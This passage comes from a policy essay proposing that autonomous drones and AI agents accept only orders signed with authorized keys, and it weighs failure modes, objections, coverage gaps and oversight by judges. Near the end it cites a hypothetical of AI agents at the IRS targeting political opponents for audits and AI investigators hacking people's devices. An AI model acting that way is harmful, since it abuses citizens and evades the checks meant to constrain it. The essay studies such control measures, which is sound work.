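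Dependence on a single key system is a more serious worry. A faulty update that made every certificate look expired could ground thousands of drones at once, while rifles and howitzers would still work. An enemy would have a strong reason to cause such a fault. Separate keys for each regional command, gradual software updates and a recorded override for self-defense would limit the damage but not remove the risk. That risk is a good reason to apply the rule first to long-range attack drones that choose their own targets, and to extend it to air defenses only after the system has proved reliable.

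The check doesn't take responsibility away from the officer, though others may object that responsibility belongs to people and that a machine shouldn't decide whether an order counts. The signed order would make it harder for a commander to blame the crew or the software afterward. The crew would still have to refuse a clearly unlawful order, even if the drone had accepted it.

A simpler objection is that the problem may be too rare to justify the expense. Armies already rely on discipline, guarded storage and the fact that preparing a weapon usually takes several people. Those measures may be enough for a drone that needs a crew of six, but they are weaker when one person can launch 50 drones from a laptop without help. The Pentagon could therefore base the requirement partly on how much force one person can release.

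### Weapons and agencies the rule would miss

Even a rule in the directive's general policy wouldn't cover excluded systems such as mines and cyber weapons, or targeting software that officials treated as a planning tool. It would cover weapons exempt from senior review, but a service might test the authorization check and approve the results itself. The Pentagon could narrow that gap by adding the test results to the written determination that a weapon is exempt.

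The directive leaves foreign sales of these weapons to existing procedures on technology security and foreign disclosure. A foreign buyer would presumably want its own keys. If the buyer were a dictator, the authorization check would help prevent officers from turning the drones against the regime. The Under Secretary for Policy, who approves the Pentagon's position on such sales, should consider this problem before offering the check as a safety measure.

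Authority over the same National Guard weapon can change, because the chain of command sometimes runs to a governor rather than the President. When a governor is in command, a drone that accepted only certificates from a federal command would be useless to the governor. A drone that also accepted the governor's certificates would need a clear rule, settled before any dispute, about which took priority.

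Agencies outside the Pentagon, such as the Central Intelligence Agency or a federal police force, would need a statute or rules of their own. Congress could apply the same requirement to all of them by attaching conditions to their funding, though each would need a different list of people who may authorize force.

Much of the government's power over citizens doesn't involve weapons. O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan imagine AI agents at the Internal Revenue Service choosing political opponents for audits, and AI investigators hacking into people's devices. Requiring a superior's signature would do little to prevent this, since the superior may be the one who wants it done. But the law already requires a judge outside the agency to approve many searches. An AI investigator that couldn't open a suspect's files without a warrant signed with a judge's key would face a stronger check than any drone whose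 orders come entirely from its own chain of command.
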